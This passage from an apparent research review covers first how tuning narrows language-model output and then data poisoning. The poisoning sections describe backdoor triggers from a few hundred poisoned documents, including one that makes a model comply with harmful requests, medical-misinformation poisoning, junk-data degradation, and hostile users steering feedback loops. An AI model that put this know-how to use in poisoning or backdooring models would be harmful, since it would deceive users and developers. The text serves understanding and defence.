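Karouzos and colleagues therefore advise developers who want variety not to rely on one or two teacher models. That seems sensible, but the two sets of examples differ in other ways. The Instruct set leaves out the written reasoning and adds examples of using software tools, and its named source models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1) all come from OpenAI. The experiment also had no matched model trained on human-written answers, so it can't separate the effect of machine-written examples from that of narrow ones.

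Fine-tuning examples can also teach a model specific habits. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced two of one open model's stock story elements, the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. If several developers train on answers from the same teacher model, their models could pick up the same habits, which would explain some of the similarity between different companies' models.

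### Preference tuning

In preference tuning, people or automatic judges compare answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for answer $y$ to request $x$, and let $p_0$ be the model's original distribution. The developer looks for a new distribution $p$ that earns a high reward without moving too far from the original, with a number $\beta$ setting the penalty for moving. The quantity to maximise is the left-hand side of

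$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(x,y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0)=\beta\ln Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^{*}),$$

where

$$p^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand side is largest when $p$ equals $p^{*}$. The ideal tuned probability is therefore proportional to the original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one earns 0.2 more reward. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the better answer's odds rise to $e^2$, or about 7 to 1, a probability of 88%. If $\beta$ is 0.05, its probability rises to 98%. (In the simplest case of the curation described earlier, $t$ rounds have the same effect as one round of preference tuning with $\beta=1/t$.) But if both answers earn the same reward, the formula leaves their proportions unchanged, so in theory preference tuning shouldn't reduce variety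 among equally good answers.

Zhang and colleagues think it does so because raters prefer familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They use the base model's own probability as a measure of familiarity and write the reward as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\ln p_0(y\mid x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (They also include a term that depends only on the request and cancels out.) Substituting this into the formula gives

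$$p^{*}(y\mid x)\propto p_0(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Any positive bias therefore raises the original probability to a power above 1. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the power is 3. If two equally useful answers start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their probabilities become 0.77 and 0.23, because 0.6³ is 0.216 and 0.4³ is 0.064. Sampling from the original probabilities at a temperature of one-third would have the same effect.

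This could also explain why different companies' models agree. If two base models both give these answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, they choose the same one 52% of the time. At a power of 3 they match 65% of the time, and at a power of 10, 97%. Shared web text would give the models the same favourite answer, and the bias would make each model choose it more often.

### Testing the typicality bias

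The researchers tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether raters scored the more typical answer as more helpful. They measured typicality by an answer's average log probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5.

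The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When an answer was one standard deviation more typical than its rival, its odds of being the more helpful one were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high. The bias remained, with $\alpha$ at 0.46 to 0.49, when the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness. Five smaller base models also gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs across four preference datasets, compared with 50% by chance.

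These results are good evidence that raters tend to prefer predictable text, but weaker evidence that they prefer it because it's familiar. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and clear writing may well be more predictable. A preference for clarity wouldn't be a bias towards the familiar, though it would still narrow the model's output.

The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, whereas the test used the average per token. For a 100-token answer, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 on the average amounts to only 0.0057 on the total. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the power would be about 1.06, rather than the 6.7 that comes from putting 0.57 straight into the formula. Even 1.06 can matter for long answers, whose total probabilities may differ by factors of millions, but it is far below the 3 in the example.

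### When preference tuning reduces variety

Robert Kirk and colleagues, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from a reward based on people's preferences. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary, this training made answers more alike, both for the same request and across different requests.

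*Verbalized Sampling* reports a large drop in variety for Tulu 3, an open family of models built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. On a scale where 100% is the maximum, the base model scored 22.5%. The score fell to 5.3% after fine-tuning on examples and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Researchers disagree about which stage does the most damage. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, a study by Liu found that fine-tuning on examples preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After tuning, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, produced answers with only one meaning. (For factual questions, some of that agreement is desirable.)

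In Olmo 3, preference tuning with DPO reduced variety a lot in Instruct but only a little in Think, which had little left to lose. The effect of preference tuning therefore seems to depend on how varied the model's output is beforehand, and researchers who study only one model family can easily blame the wrong training stage. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the stage with the largest loss differs between families.

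### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Developers also train models on maths, programming and other tasks where a program can check the answer. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the preference formula multiplies every correct answer's probability by the same factor, so wrong answers become rarer and the correct ones keep their relative proportions.

Practice can differ from this ideal because training uses a limited number of attempts. Suppose a model finds an unusual correct solution in 1% of its attempts and makes eight attempts at each problem. The unusual solution will be missing from about 92% of these groups of eight. In those groups, training reinforces more common solutions and gives the unusual one no reward.

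Reinforcement learning slightly increased variety in Olmo's Think model, but in Instruct it removed variety equal to 37% of the base model's on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The kind of reward also mattered in RL-Zero. Models trained to follow formatting instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, while those trained on code kept 88%. However, RL-Zero models got only 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems right on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

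Researchers also disagree about whether this training narrows the range of problems a model can solve. They usually test this with pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. A model that solves each of two problems on 2% of attempts has an average pass@1 of 2% but a pass@256 of over 99%. If training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% because the model is much more reliable on average, but pass@256 falls to 50% because it can now solve only one of the problems.

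Yue and colleagues reported such a pattern in 2025 (discussed in Yang, 2026, *What Outcome RL Buys*). Trained models did better on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both had hundreds of attempts. On two sets of maths problems, at most 1% were solved only by the trained model, with up to 1,024 attempts.

Yang compared 20 released models with the models they started from, using eight attempts per problem in maths and physics. Yang's measure of new ability, reach, is the trained model's score on problems the starting model failed, minus the starting model's score on problems the trained model failed. A model failed a problem if it finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points to the success rate on any of the four problem sets. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or from getting familiar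 kinds of problem right more often. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, about five held up when Yang resampled the answers or read them.

This supports the view that such training adds little new ability, but it doesn't show much narrowing either. Reach was close to zero on average, so gains and losses roughly balanced. Eight attempts are too few to detect the losses that Yue and colleagues saw with hundreds. All 20 models started from versions that had already learned to reason at length, which may have left less to gain.

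*AuXSpec* (2026) reports the opposite result for a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal descriptions of what a program should do. With 256 attempts at each of about 300 problems, the trained model solved 96.3%, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned model it started from. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and failed on one that the starting model solved. The gap narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, but the starting model with 256 attempts still did worse than the trained model with eight.

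The starting model may explain the difference. Other researchers have reported that prolonged training most expands the range of problems a model can solve when the starting model is weak. Reinforcement learning probably adds more on an unfamiliar kind of task than on competition maths, which the models in Yang's study had already trained on extensively. The evidence so far doesn't support a general claim that reinforcement learning narrows what models can solve.

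### Chat formats

A chatbot receives each request inside a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. According to Karouzos and colleagues, *The Price of Format* (Longfei Yun and colleagues, 2025) argues that these templates reduce variety. To isolate the effect, a researcher would give base and tuned models the same requests with and without the template.

Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think models from writing out their reasoning. Variety hardly changed in most tasks, so the written reasoning wasn't what made the final answers alike. Accuracy did fall, by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on geometry problems.

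Answer format does matter in Parikh's study of structured output. Parikh found 144 cases where a model habitually gave an unusual answer in plain text, such as "gouda" for a cheese, then asked each question 20 more times in plain text and in JSON. The format significantly changed the answers in 76 cases, often towards the one most other models gave. But the study tested only deployed models, so it can't show whether base models would react the same way. It also tested requested answer formats, not chat templates.

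### How much variety is worth restoring

Some of the variety that tuning removes consists of mistakes. To separate out this part, Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss in variety remained. The figure was 57% to 64% for maths, 38% for one set of programming problems and under 10% for another.

Variety among correct answers is useful in practice. On algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and taking the most common of 16 answers improved its accuracy by 15%, compared with 7% for the Think model.

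In creative writing, the base model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 effectively different ones, and the tuned models' to about 2.6. The tuned models' stories were more alike in meaning, although their wording was more varied. A language model acting as judge preferred the tuned models' stories in more than 97% of comparisons. Going back to the base model would therefore restore variety but greatly reduce quality.

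### Raising the temperature

The easiest remedy is to sample at a higher temperature. In the idealised formula for typicality bias, a temperature of 3 would exactly cancel a power of 3 for equally useful answers. But real models choose one token at a time, and a high temperature makes errors more likely at every step. When Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4 on poems, higher settings generally increased variety and reduced quality.

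Some preferences are too strong for a higher temperature to overcome. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested requests for which every option should have been equally likely. Models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases, the gap between the model's raw scores for the options exceeded 14, which makes the higher-scoring option over a million times as likely as the other at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, it would still be about 1,100 times as likely.

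### Asking for several answers

If a model always gave its most likely response, a request for one joke about coffee would return the same joke every time, but a request for five would return five different jokes. Zhang and colleagues therefore prompt the model for several answers at once, each with a probability, a method they call verbalized sampling. They compared it with other prompts on poems, stories and jokes, using embeddings to score variety from 0 to 100 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to grade quality on the same scale.

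| Request | Poems: variety / quality | Stories: variety / quality | Jokes: variety / quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 / 61.9 | 22.2 / 59.3 | 30.0 / 84.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 / 61.2 | 29.6 / 56.9 | 58.8 / 82.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 / 61.0 | 34.7 / 56.5 | 62.5 / 82.8 |
| Reasoning first, then five with probabilities | 25.8 / 64.7 | 38.2 / 57.4 | 62.9 / 83.0 |

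Asking for five answers with probabilities gave much more variety and lowered quality by about one to three points. Most of the gain in variety came from asking for a list. A list without probabilities provided about 60% of the gain for stories, two-thirds for poems and nearly 90% for jokes. But human raters found stories from these lists hardly more varied than stories from single requests. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the dissimilarity of pairs of stories at 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for lists without probabilities and 3.06 for lists with them.

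The averages also hide differences between models. With probabilities, the quality score for GPT-4.1-mini's stories fell from 50.1 to 43.4, while the score for OpenAI's o3 rose slightly, from 70.7 to 71.5. The score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's poems rose from 60.6 to 69.7, but the same model graded them.

An independent comparison in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* found little benefit from asking for probabilities. With GPT-4o, 100 answers from an ordinary request for a full list covered 93% of the possible answers to simple questions. The original verbalized sampling prompt covered 78%, and a version that didn't ask for probabilities covered 76%. The rest of the wording seems to have mattered more than the request for probabilities.

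Zhang and colleagues say that their method recovers about two-thirds of the base model's variety in Tulu 3, raising the score after DPO from 5.3% to about 15%. However, the model writes its answers in a list and can make each one different from those before it, while the base model's answers came from separate draws. So the higher score doesn't prove that the original distribution has returned.

In one test, GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 maths questions, another model answered them, and the researchers fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the results. Its average accuracy on three maths tests was 34.5% when the researchers requested questions one at a time, 42.1% when they requested lists, and 45.5% when they requested lists with probabilities, against a baseline of 40.7%. A developer could therefore make synthetic data improve a model instead of harming it just by changing the prompt. Requesting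 lists makes outputs longer and slower to generate, and quality tends to fall as the list grows.

### Changing the training

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't solve the problem just by changing how they use a finished model. Their evidence comes from switching off the model's written reasoning, and they didn't test asking for several answers. Still, a change in training would help people who ask an ordinary question and read one reply.

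One option is to change how training penalises missing answers. The $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^{*})$ in the preference formula is a "reverse" divergence, which penalises the model only slightly for leaving out good answers. If two answers should each have a probability of 50% and the model gives one of them 99%, the reverse divergence is 0.64. It can't exceed 0.69 even if the second answer disappears. The "forward" divergence, with $p$ and $p^{*}$ swapped, is 1.61 in the same case and grows without limit as the second answer vanishes. Karouzos and colleagues think a change of this kind, or a direct constraint on variety, may be necessary because Think and Instruct ended up with similarly little variety despite their different data.

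Other methods teach the model to produce different kinds of answer on demand. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with special tokens, each meant to produce a different kind. *PRISM* (2026) lets the developer steer between several correct solutions, which widens the range of attempts during reinforcement learning. It reports that this preserved variety during training on maths and code, whereas models that started from ordinary fine-tuning collapsed. Unlike a new prompt, these methods require access to the model's parameters, so most users have to wait for a developer to adopt them.

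However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that some models, on some datasets, already give more varied output than the data they should match. In those cases, an objective that always rewards variety would make the mismatch worse.

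## Can poisoned training data lower a model's general quality?

Unlike most of the damage described so far, data poisoning is deliberate, and attackers can have different aims. In a triggered attack, the model behaves normally until a particular input appears, then does something the attacker has chosen. Other attackers want the model to repeat false claims about one subject. Untargeted degradation, the aim closest to model collapse, would make the model worse in general.

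People often cite evidence about one of these aims as if it applied to another. Xie and Hu, for example, define data poisoning as an attempt to degrade a model's performance, then include hidden triggers as a type of poisoning. But someone who plants a trigger usually wants the model to perform normally otherwise, because an obvious decline could lead someone to inspect it. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that attackers can undermine the validity of a language model just by hosting harmful information online. The study behind that article found that poisoned models made more harmful medical statements but did about as well as unpoisoned ones on standard medical tests.

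### Gibberish after a trigger

The most cited result concerns a triggered attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase.

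The researchers trained each size of model on about 20 tokens per parameter, which uses computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. With 250, the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200 by the end of training. The researchers considered a rise of 50 enough to produce noticeable gibberish.

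The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens in the standard training set for the smallest model, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion for the largest. The share fell by a factor of more than 20, yet the attack worked about equally well. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

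The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in other tests. Souly and colleagues resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. This second attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned examples whether the fine-tuning data contained 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

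### Why 250 documents need not harm the rest of the model

Ordinary documents almost never contain the trigger phrase, so they give the model almost no competing evidence about what should follow it. This is true whether the training set contains 6 billion tokens or 260 billion, which probably explains much of why the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

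When the trigger is absent, the model has billions of tokens of ordinary text to learn from, and the poisoned documents are a tiny part of the relevant training data. Souly and colleagues found that the models still wrote coherent text without the trigger. However, they measured the attack's success by comparing each model's output with and without the trigger, and none of the 72 models trained on entirely clean data. They could have missed a slight decline in everything a model wrote.

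The Pythia experiment tested this more directly. After poisoning the model and training it a little longer on clean text, the researchers compared it with the original on eight standard tests. Four scores rose slightly, three fell and one stayed the same. The largest change was a drop of 1 percentage point, on a test of logical reasoning, and the average change was less than 0.1 percentage points. At first, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes also made the model switch to German, but this faded quickly with further clean training.

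The experiments were designed to leave general performance unchanged, and the evidence suggests that they did, so they don't show that 250 documents can make a model worse in general. For comparison, 1% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training set would be about 1.5 million documents of the same average length as those 250.

Later training may also remove a trigger. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. Souly and colleagues also report that their pretraining attacks did not persist after fine-tuning, but they tested this only on fairly small models with a simple form of fine-tuning. They cite a 2024 study by Yiming Zhang and colleagues in which gibberish attacks persisted after fine-tuning and preference tuning.

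### How much harm a small share can do to an ideal learner

A short calculation shows why general harm should need far more poison. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the training documents is poisoned. If $P(x)$ is the probability of a document $x$ in the clean data and $Q(x)$ its probability in the poison, its probability in the whole training set is

$$M(x)=(1-\varepsilon)P(x)+\varepsilon Q(x).$$

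Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, use the same formula, known as the Huber contamination model, to describe noisy web text. Now suppose that a model learns $M$ perfectly. Since $\varepsilon Q(x)$ can't be negative, $M(x)$ is at least $(1-\varepsilon)P(x)$. Taking minus the logarithm of both gives

$$-\ln M(x)\le-\ln P(x)-\ln(1-\varepsilon).$$

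The left-hand side is the model's loss on the document, and $-\ln P(x)$ is the loss it would have had without poison. The poison therefore adds at most $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ to the loss on any clean document.

| Poisoned share of documents | Most that the loss on a clean document can rise |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.00001 |
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.69 |

These figures are in nats, the unit for a loss measured with natural logarithms, and they apply to whole documents. At 1%, the model's loss on a clean document of 1,000 tokens is higher by about 0.00001 nats per token.

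The ideal model's predictions worsen so little because it only has to distinguish poisoned documents from ordinary ones. At the start of a document, it assigns a small probability to the document being poisoned. If the document is ordinary, that probability soon falls close to zero, and the model predicts the rest as well as it would have without the poisoned data.

The bound holds whatever the poisoned documents contain, so even a perfectly designed attack could not raise an ideal learner's average loss on clean text by more than this. If no poisoned document is identical to a clean one, as Ru and colleagues assume in their analysis of noise, $Q(x)$ is zero for every clean document and the rise is exactly $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$. Any overlap makes the rise smaller.

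But the assumptions are strong. The model must learn the mixture exactly, which would take unlimited data and computing power, as well as enough parameters to represent both kinds of text. The linear models in *Strong Model Collapse* can't do this, because a single set of weights has to fit both sources. The developer must also mix the poison with the clean data instead of training on one after the other. Harm here means only a higher average loss on clean documents like those in the training set, and a model with an excellent average loss can still give dangerous answers about one drug.

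### Random noise in pretraining

Ru and colleagues tested how much random text harms real networks. They pretrained 124-million-parameter models with GPT-2's design on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about 8 billion tokens. They mixed random tokens into three of the training sets, making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data, and trained an otherwise identical control model on clean text. They trained every model for 300,000 steps and measured its loss on clean web pages.

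With 5% noise, the loss was 0.2% higher than the control's, and with 20% it was about 1% higher. The noisy models kept improving with longer training. The difference was smaller when the researchers compared models that had seen the same amount of clean text, so some of the apparent harm came from using training steps on noise.

The harm in this test was small, but still much greater than it would be for an ideal learner. If the control's loss was 3 nats per token, which is typical for a model of this size, a 1% rise would add 0.03 nats per token, or about 31 nats over the 1,024 tokens that the model reads at a time. The bound for 20% poison is 0.22 nats for a whole document. Real networks have limited capacity and training time, so the bound is a poor guide to the size of the harm.

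The models were also about equally useful for other tasks. When the researchers trained a simple linear classifier on each model's internal features, average accuracy on four sets of texts was 71.2% for the control and between 71.1% and 71.3% for the three noisy models. On text from arXiv and Wikipedia, the noisy models even had slightly lower loss than the control.

The paper also mentions a 1.5% drop in accuracy, but for a different model. Its training data contained 5% noise of a second kind, in which the random tokens clustered around the middle of the vocabulary list. That model predicted clean web pages better than the one with 5% ordinary noise, but its average accuracy with the linear classifier was only 69.8%. It matched the control with a slightly more complex classifier, so the features may have become harder to use without losing much information.

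Ru and colleagues proposed a fine-tuning method to make the classifiers less sensitive to disturbances. It raised the linear classifier's accuracy by up to about 0.9 percentage points for the noisy models, but also by 0.7 points for the control, so the gain is not evidence that fine-tuning repaired damage from noise.

Random tokens are a weak form of poison because a model can distinguish them from real text almost immediately. Ru and colleagues think multilingual models can learn English and French together for the same reason, since the two languages are easy to tell apart. Poison that looked like ordinary text but contradicted it would be harder to separate, so this experiment doesn't show the most damage a deliberate attacker could do.

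### Why narrow subjects are more exposed

Poisoned data could seriously harm a model's answers on one subject even within the bound on general harm. Suppose one in 10,000 clean documents is about hoopoes, and someone adds false documents about hoopoes amounting to 0.001% of the training set. The false documents would then make up about 9% of the training documents about hoopoes.

If a subject accounts for a share $s$ of the clean documents, and all the poison is about that subject, the poisoned share within it is

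$$\varepsilon_s=\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)s}.$$

Once a prompt has established the subject, the loss on the rest of a clean document can rise by up to $-\ln(1-\varepsilon_s)$. The figures in the table are for a corpus in which 0.001% of all documents are poisoned.

| Subject's share of clean documents | Poisoned share of text on the subject | Most that the loss can rise once the subject is known |
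|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 0.01% | 9% | 0.10 |
| 0.001% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.0001% | 91% | 2.4 |
| None | 100% | No limit |

The last row describes a trigger phrase, which no clean document contains. Triggered attacks are therefore the extreme case of attacks on a narrow subject, and they can succeed with a share of the data too small to affect much else.

This is consistent with the bound for whole documents. The poison also raises the probability the model assigns to the subject coming up, so it predicts the opening of a real document about hoopoes better than before. That gain offsets most of the harm to its predictions of the rest of the document. It doesn't help someone who asks about hoopoes, because the question already contains the opening. The poison still can't do much harm to the average over all subjects, since any subject in which poison dominates must be rare.

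### False medical claims

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), published in *Nature Medicine*, reports the best-known test of this kind. According to the study's supplement, the first experiments used models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 31.4 billion tokens. One was a control. For six others, the researchers replaced 0.5% or 1% of the training data with machine-written articles containing false claims about general medicine, neurosurgery or medications. They manually checked hundreds of passages from the poisoned and control models for harmful content.

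Later experiments used false claims about vaccines and poisoned a much smaller share of the training data. In a passage quoted by Futurism, the researchers say that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. This figure probably comes from a 4-billion-parameter model trained on about 105 billion tokens. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that over 7% of answers were harmful when the same share was replaced, which may refer to the smaller model, and that over 10% contained wrong information when the share was 0.01%.

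These effects are large for such small doses, but they are compatible with the calculation for narrow subjects. An ideal learner would repeat the poison no more often than its share of the text on the subject. If the 4.8% increase is in percentage points, such a learner would show it only if false articles made up at least 4.8% of the text on vaccines. With 0.001% of the whole training set poisoned, vaccines could then account for no more than about 0.02% of the clean text. If they account for more, the model must have given the false articles extra weight, possibly because every false article dealt with vaccines at length, while many real documents mention them only in passing.

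Medical terms varied widely in frequency in the Pile, the collection of text the researchers analysed. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most common, and the names of specific medications were among the rarest. The same amount of false text would therefore affect a model's output about an obscure drug more than its output about high blood pressure.

The study found no corresponding decline in general medical performance. TechSpot reports that the poisoned models did about as well as the controls on all five medical benchmarks. These include questions from medical licensing and entrance exams, which cover many subjects, so an average score can hide errors about a few of them. The result is worrying for anyone who relies on benchmarks to check a medical model. It also suggests that the study does not demonstrate general degradation.

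According to TechSpot, neither instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of requests and answers) nor changing the prompts offset the effects of the poisoned data. The researchers developed a program that compares a model's answers with a database of medical facts. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the malicious content, according to NYU Langone. The program could protect patients, but it leaves the false claims in the model.

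### Low-quality posts in continued training

Poison that harms one subject or acts only when triggered is easy to miss on general tests. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, looked for harm on general tests. They continued the pretraining of four models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and already tuned to follow instructions, on Twitter (now X) posts that nobody had written as poison.

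The researchers defined junk in two ways. Under the first, junk posts were short and popular, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts and replies, while control posts had over 100 tokens and no such reactions. Under the second, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by quality, counting clickbait and exaggerated claims as junk. Its labels matched human annotators' labels 76% of the time.

Each training set contained about 1.22 million tokens, and the models trained on it three times. The researchers then gave every model the same instruction tuning, with 5,000 examples. The table shows Llama 3 8B Instruct's scores on difficult school science questions, which it answered after writing out its reasoning, and on finding and combining information in long texts. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

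| Junk definition and test | No posts | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and popular: science | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Short and popular: long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Low quality: science | 77.2 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 67.7 |
| Low quality: long texts | 93.9 | 93.8 | 93.4 | 93.0 | 92.9 | 86.2 |

Training only on junk clearly lowered general performance, but with 20% junk the scores were close to the control's under both definitions of junk. Under the quality definition, even 80% junk did almost no harm, so a small proportion of better posts was enough to prevent most of the decline.

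The control matters because some of the damage came from training on posts of any kind. On a test of compliance with harmful instructions, the risk score under the quality definition rose from 61.4 to 83.8 without any junk and was 84.4 with nothing but junk. Someone who compared only the first and last figures would blame the junk for a change that the control posts caused almost entirely by themselves. (Under the popularity definition, junk did make a difference, with a score of 68.0 for the control and 88.8 for the junk.)

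The first definition also mixes two properties, length and popularity. When Xing and colleagues separated them, short posts lowered the science score by 10 points compared with long ones, and popular posts lowered it by 16.6 compared with unpopular ones. In tests on long texts, length mattered more. Popularity may therefore reflect something about a post that its length does not, but it is unclear which features of popular posts cause the harm.

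The junk-trained model gave no reasoning in 84% of its wrong answers, according to GPT-4o-mini, which classified the mistakes. Some of the decline may therefore come from a habit of giving short answers, learned from short posts. But accuracy also fell, from 46.2% to 41.6%, when the model answered the science questions without writing any reasoning, which suggests that the habit is not the whole explanation. The effect varied between models. Qwen2.5 7B lost about 5 points on the science questions with reasoning, compared with 15 for Llama.

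Xing and colleagues then tried to repair the Llama model they had trained only on short, popular posts. Instruction tuning on up to 50,000 examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, helped more than further pretraining on ordinary web text. But the best repaired models remained 17.3 points below the original on science questions and 9 points below it on long texts. The junk had lowered the science score by 20 points and the long-text score by 23, so the repair recovered about a seventh of the science loss and three-fifths of the long-text loss.

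The researchers describe the damage as persistent, which is fair for the amounts of repair data they tried. But they used at most a few million tokens, a tiny amount compared with pretraining. Part of the remaining gap also comes from training on posts in general, because the control model scored 5 points below the original on science questions.

The junk amounted to less than a ten-millionth of the 15 trillion tokens in Llama 3's original training data. It did so much harm because the model trained on it last, with no clean text alongside it. The mixture bound doesn't cover this case. So when a developer updates a model with recent web pages, the share of bad text in the update matters more than its share of all the model's training data.

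## Steering a feedback loop with hostile choices or documents

Most poisoning experiments so far have trained a model only once. In a feedback loop, each later model also learns from what the previous one wrote or from the outputs its users picked. The effect of a small hostile input could therefore grow or fade over the generations.

### Users who pick bad outputs on purpose

Wei and Zhang imagine a company that recruits people to use a rival's image generator and pick pictures that most users would dislike. The rival then trains its next model on those pictures. They extend the model of honest curation described earlier, in which each round multiplies an output's probability by its preference weight.

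Let $w(x)$ be the weight that genuine users give an output, $\tilde w(x)$ the weight that hostile users give it, and $\phi$ the hostile share of the picks. If users choose from a very large number of outputs, the next model's distribution is

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\left((1-\phi)\frac{w(x)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[w]}+\phi\,\frac{\tilde w(x)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[\tilde w]}\right).$$

Falahati and colleagues' formula for two groups of honest users with different tastes has the same form. A developer who sees only the choices therefore can't be sure whether they reflect sabotage or a minority taste. Wei and Zhang warn that removing unusual choices could also remove genuine minority preferences.

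Averaging the genuine weight over the new distribution gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[w]=\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[w]+(1-\phi)\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(w)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[w]}+\phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{p_t}(w,\tilde w)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[\tilde w]}.$$

The variance term is never negative. The covariance term is positive if hostile and genuine preferences are positively correlated, and then the average keeps rising despite the hostile users. If the preferences are negatively correlated, the covariance term can outweigh the variance term, so the average may not rise. Wei and Zhang prove bounds with the same two terms for users who choose from a limited number of outputs.

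The correlation depends on what the model currently produces, so it can change sign during the loop. Suppose that genuine users give three outputs weights of 2, 1 and 0.1, and hostile users give them 1, 2 and 0.1. If all three start out equally likely, the two sets of weights are positively correlated, because both groups avoid the third output, which is gibberish. With a hostile share of 80%, the average genuine weight rises from 1.03 to 1.36 in the first round. Once the gibberish has almost gone, the correlation is negative, because the two groups rank the remaining outputs in opposite orders, and the average falls towards 1.

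### When hostile users win

A case with only two outputs shows what can happen without the guarantee. This is a calculation from Wei and Zhang's limiting formula, not a result from their paper. Genuine users give the outputs weights of 2 and 1, and hostile users reverse them. If $p$ is the current probability of the output that genuine users prefer, its next probability is

$$p\left(\frac{2(1-\phi)}{1+p}+\frac{\phi}{2-p}\right).$$

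This equals $p$ when $p$ is 0, 1 or $2-3\phi$. If the hostile share is below one-third, the preferred output still takes over completely. Between one-third and two-thirds, its probability settles at $2-3\phi$. Above two-thirds, it disappears. The table assumes that both outputs start equally likely, and its last column also assumes that half of each training set is original data in which both outputs are equally common.

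| Hostile share of picks | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | Long run | Long run, half original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.67 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 40% | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
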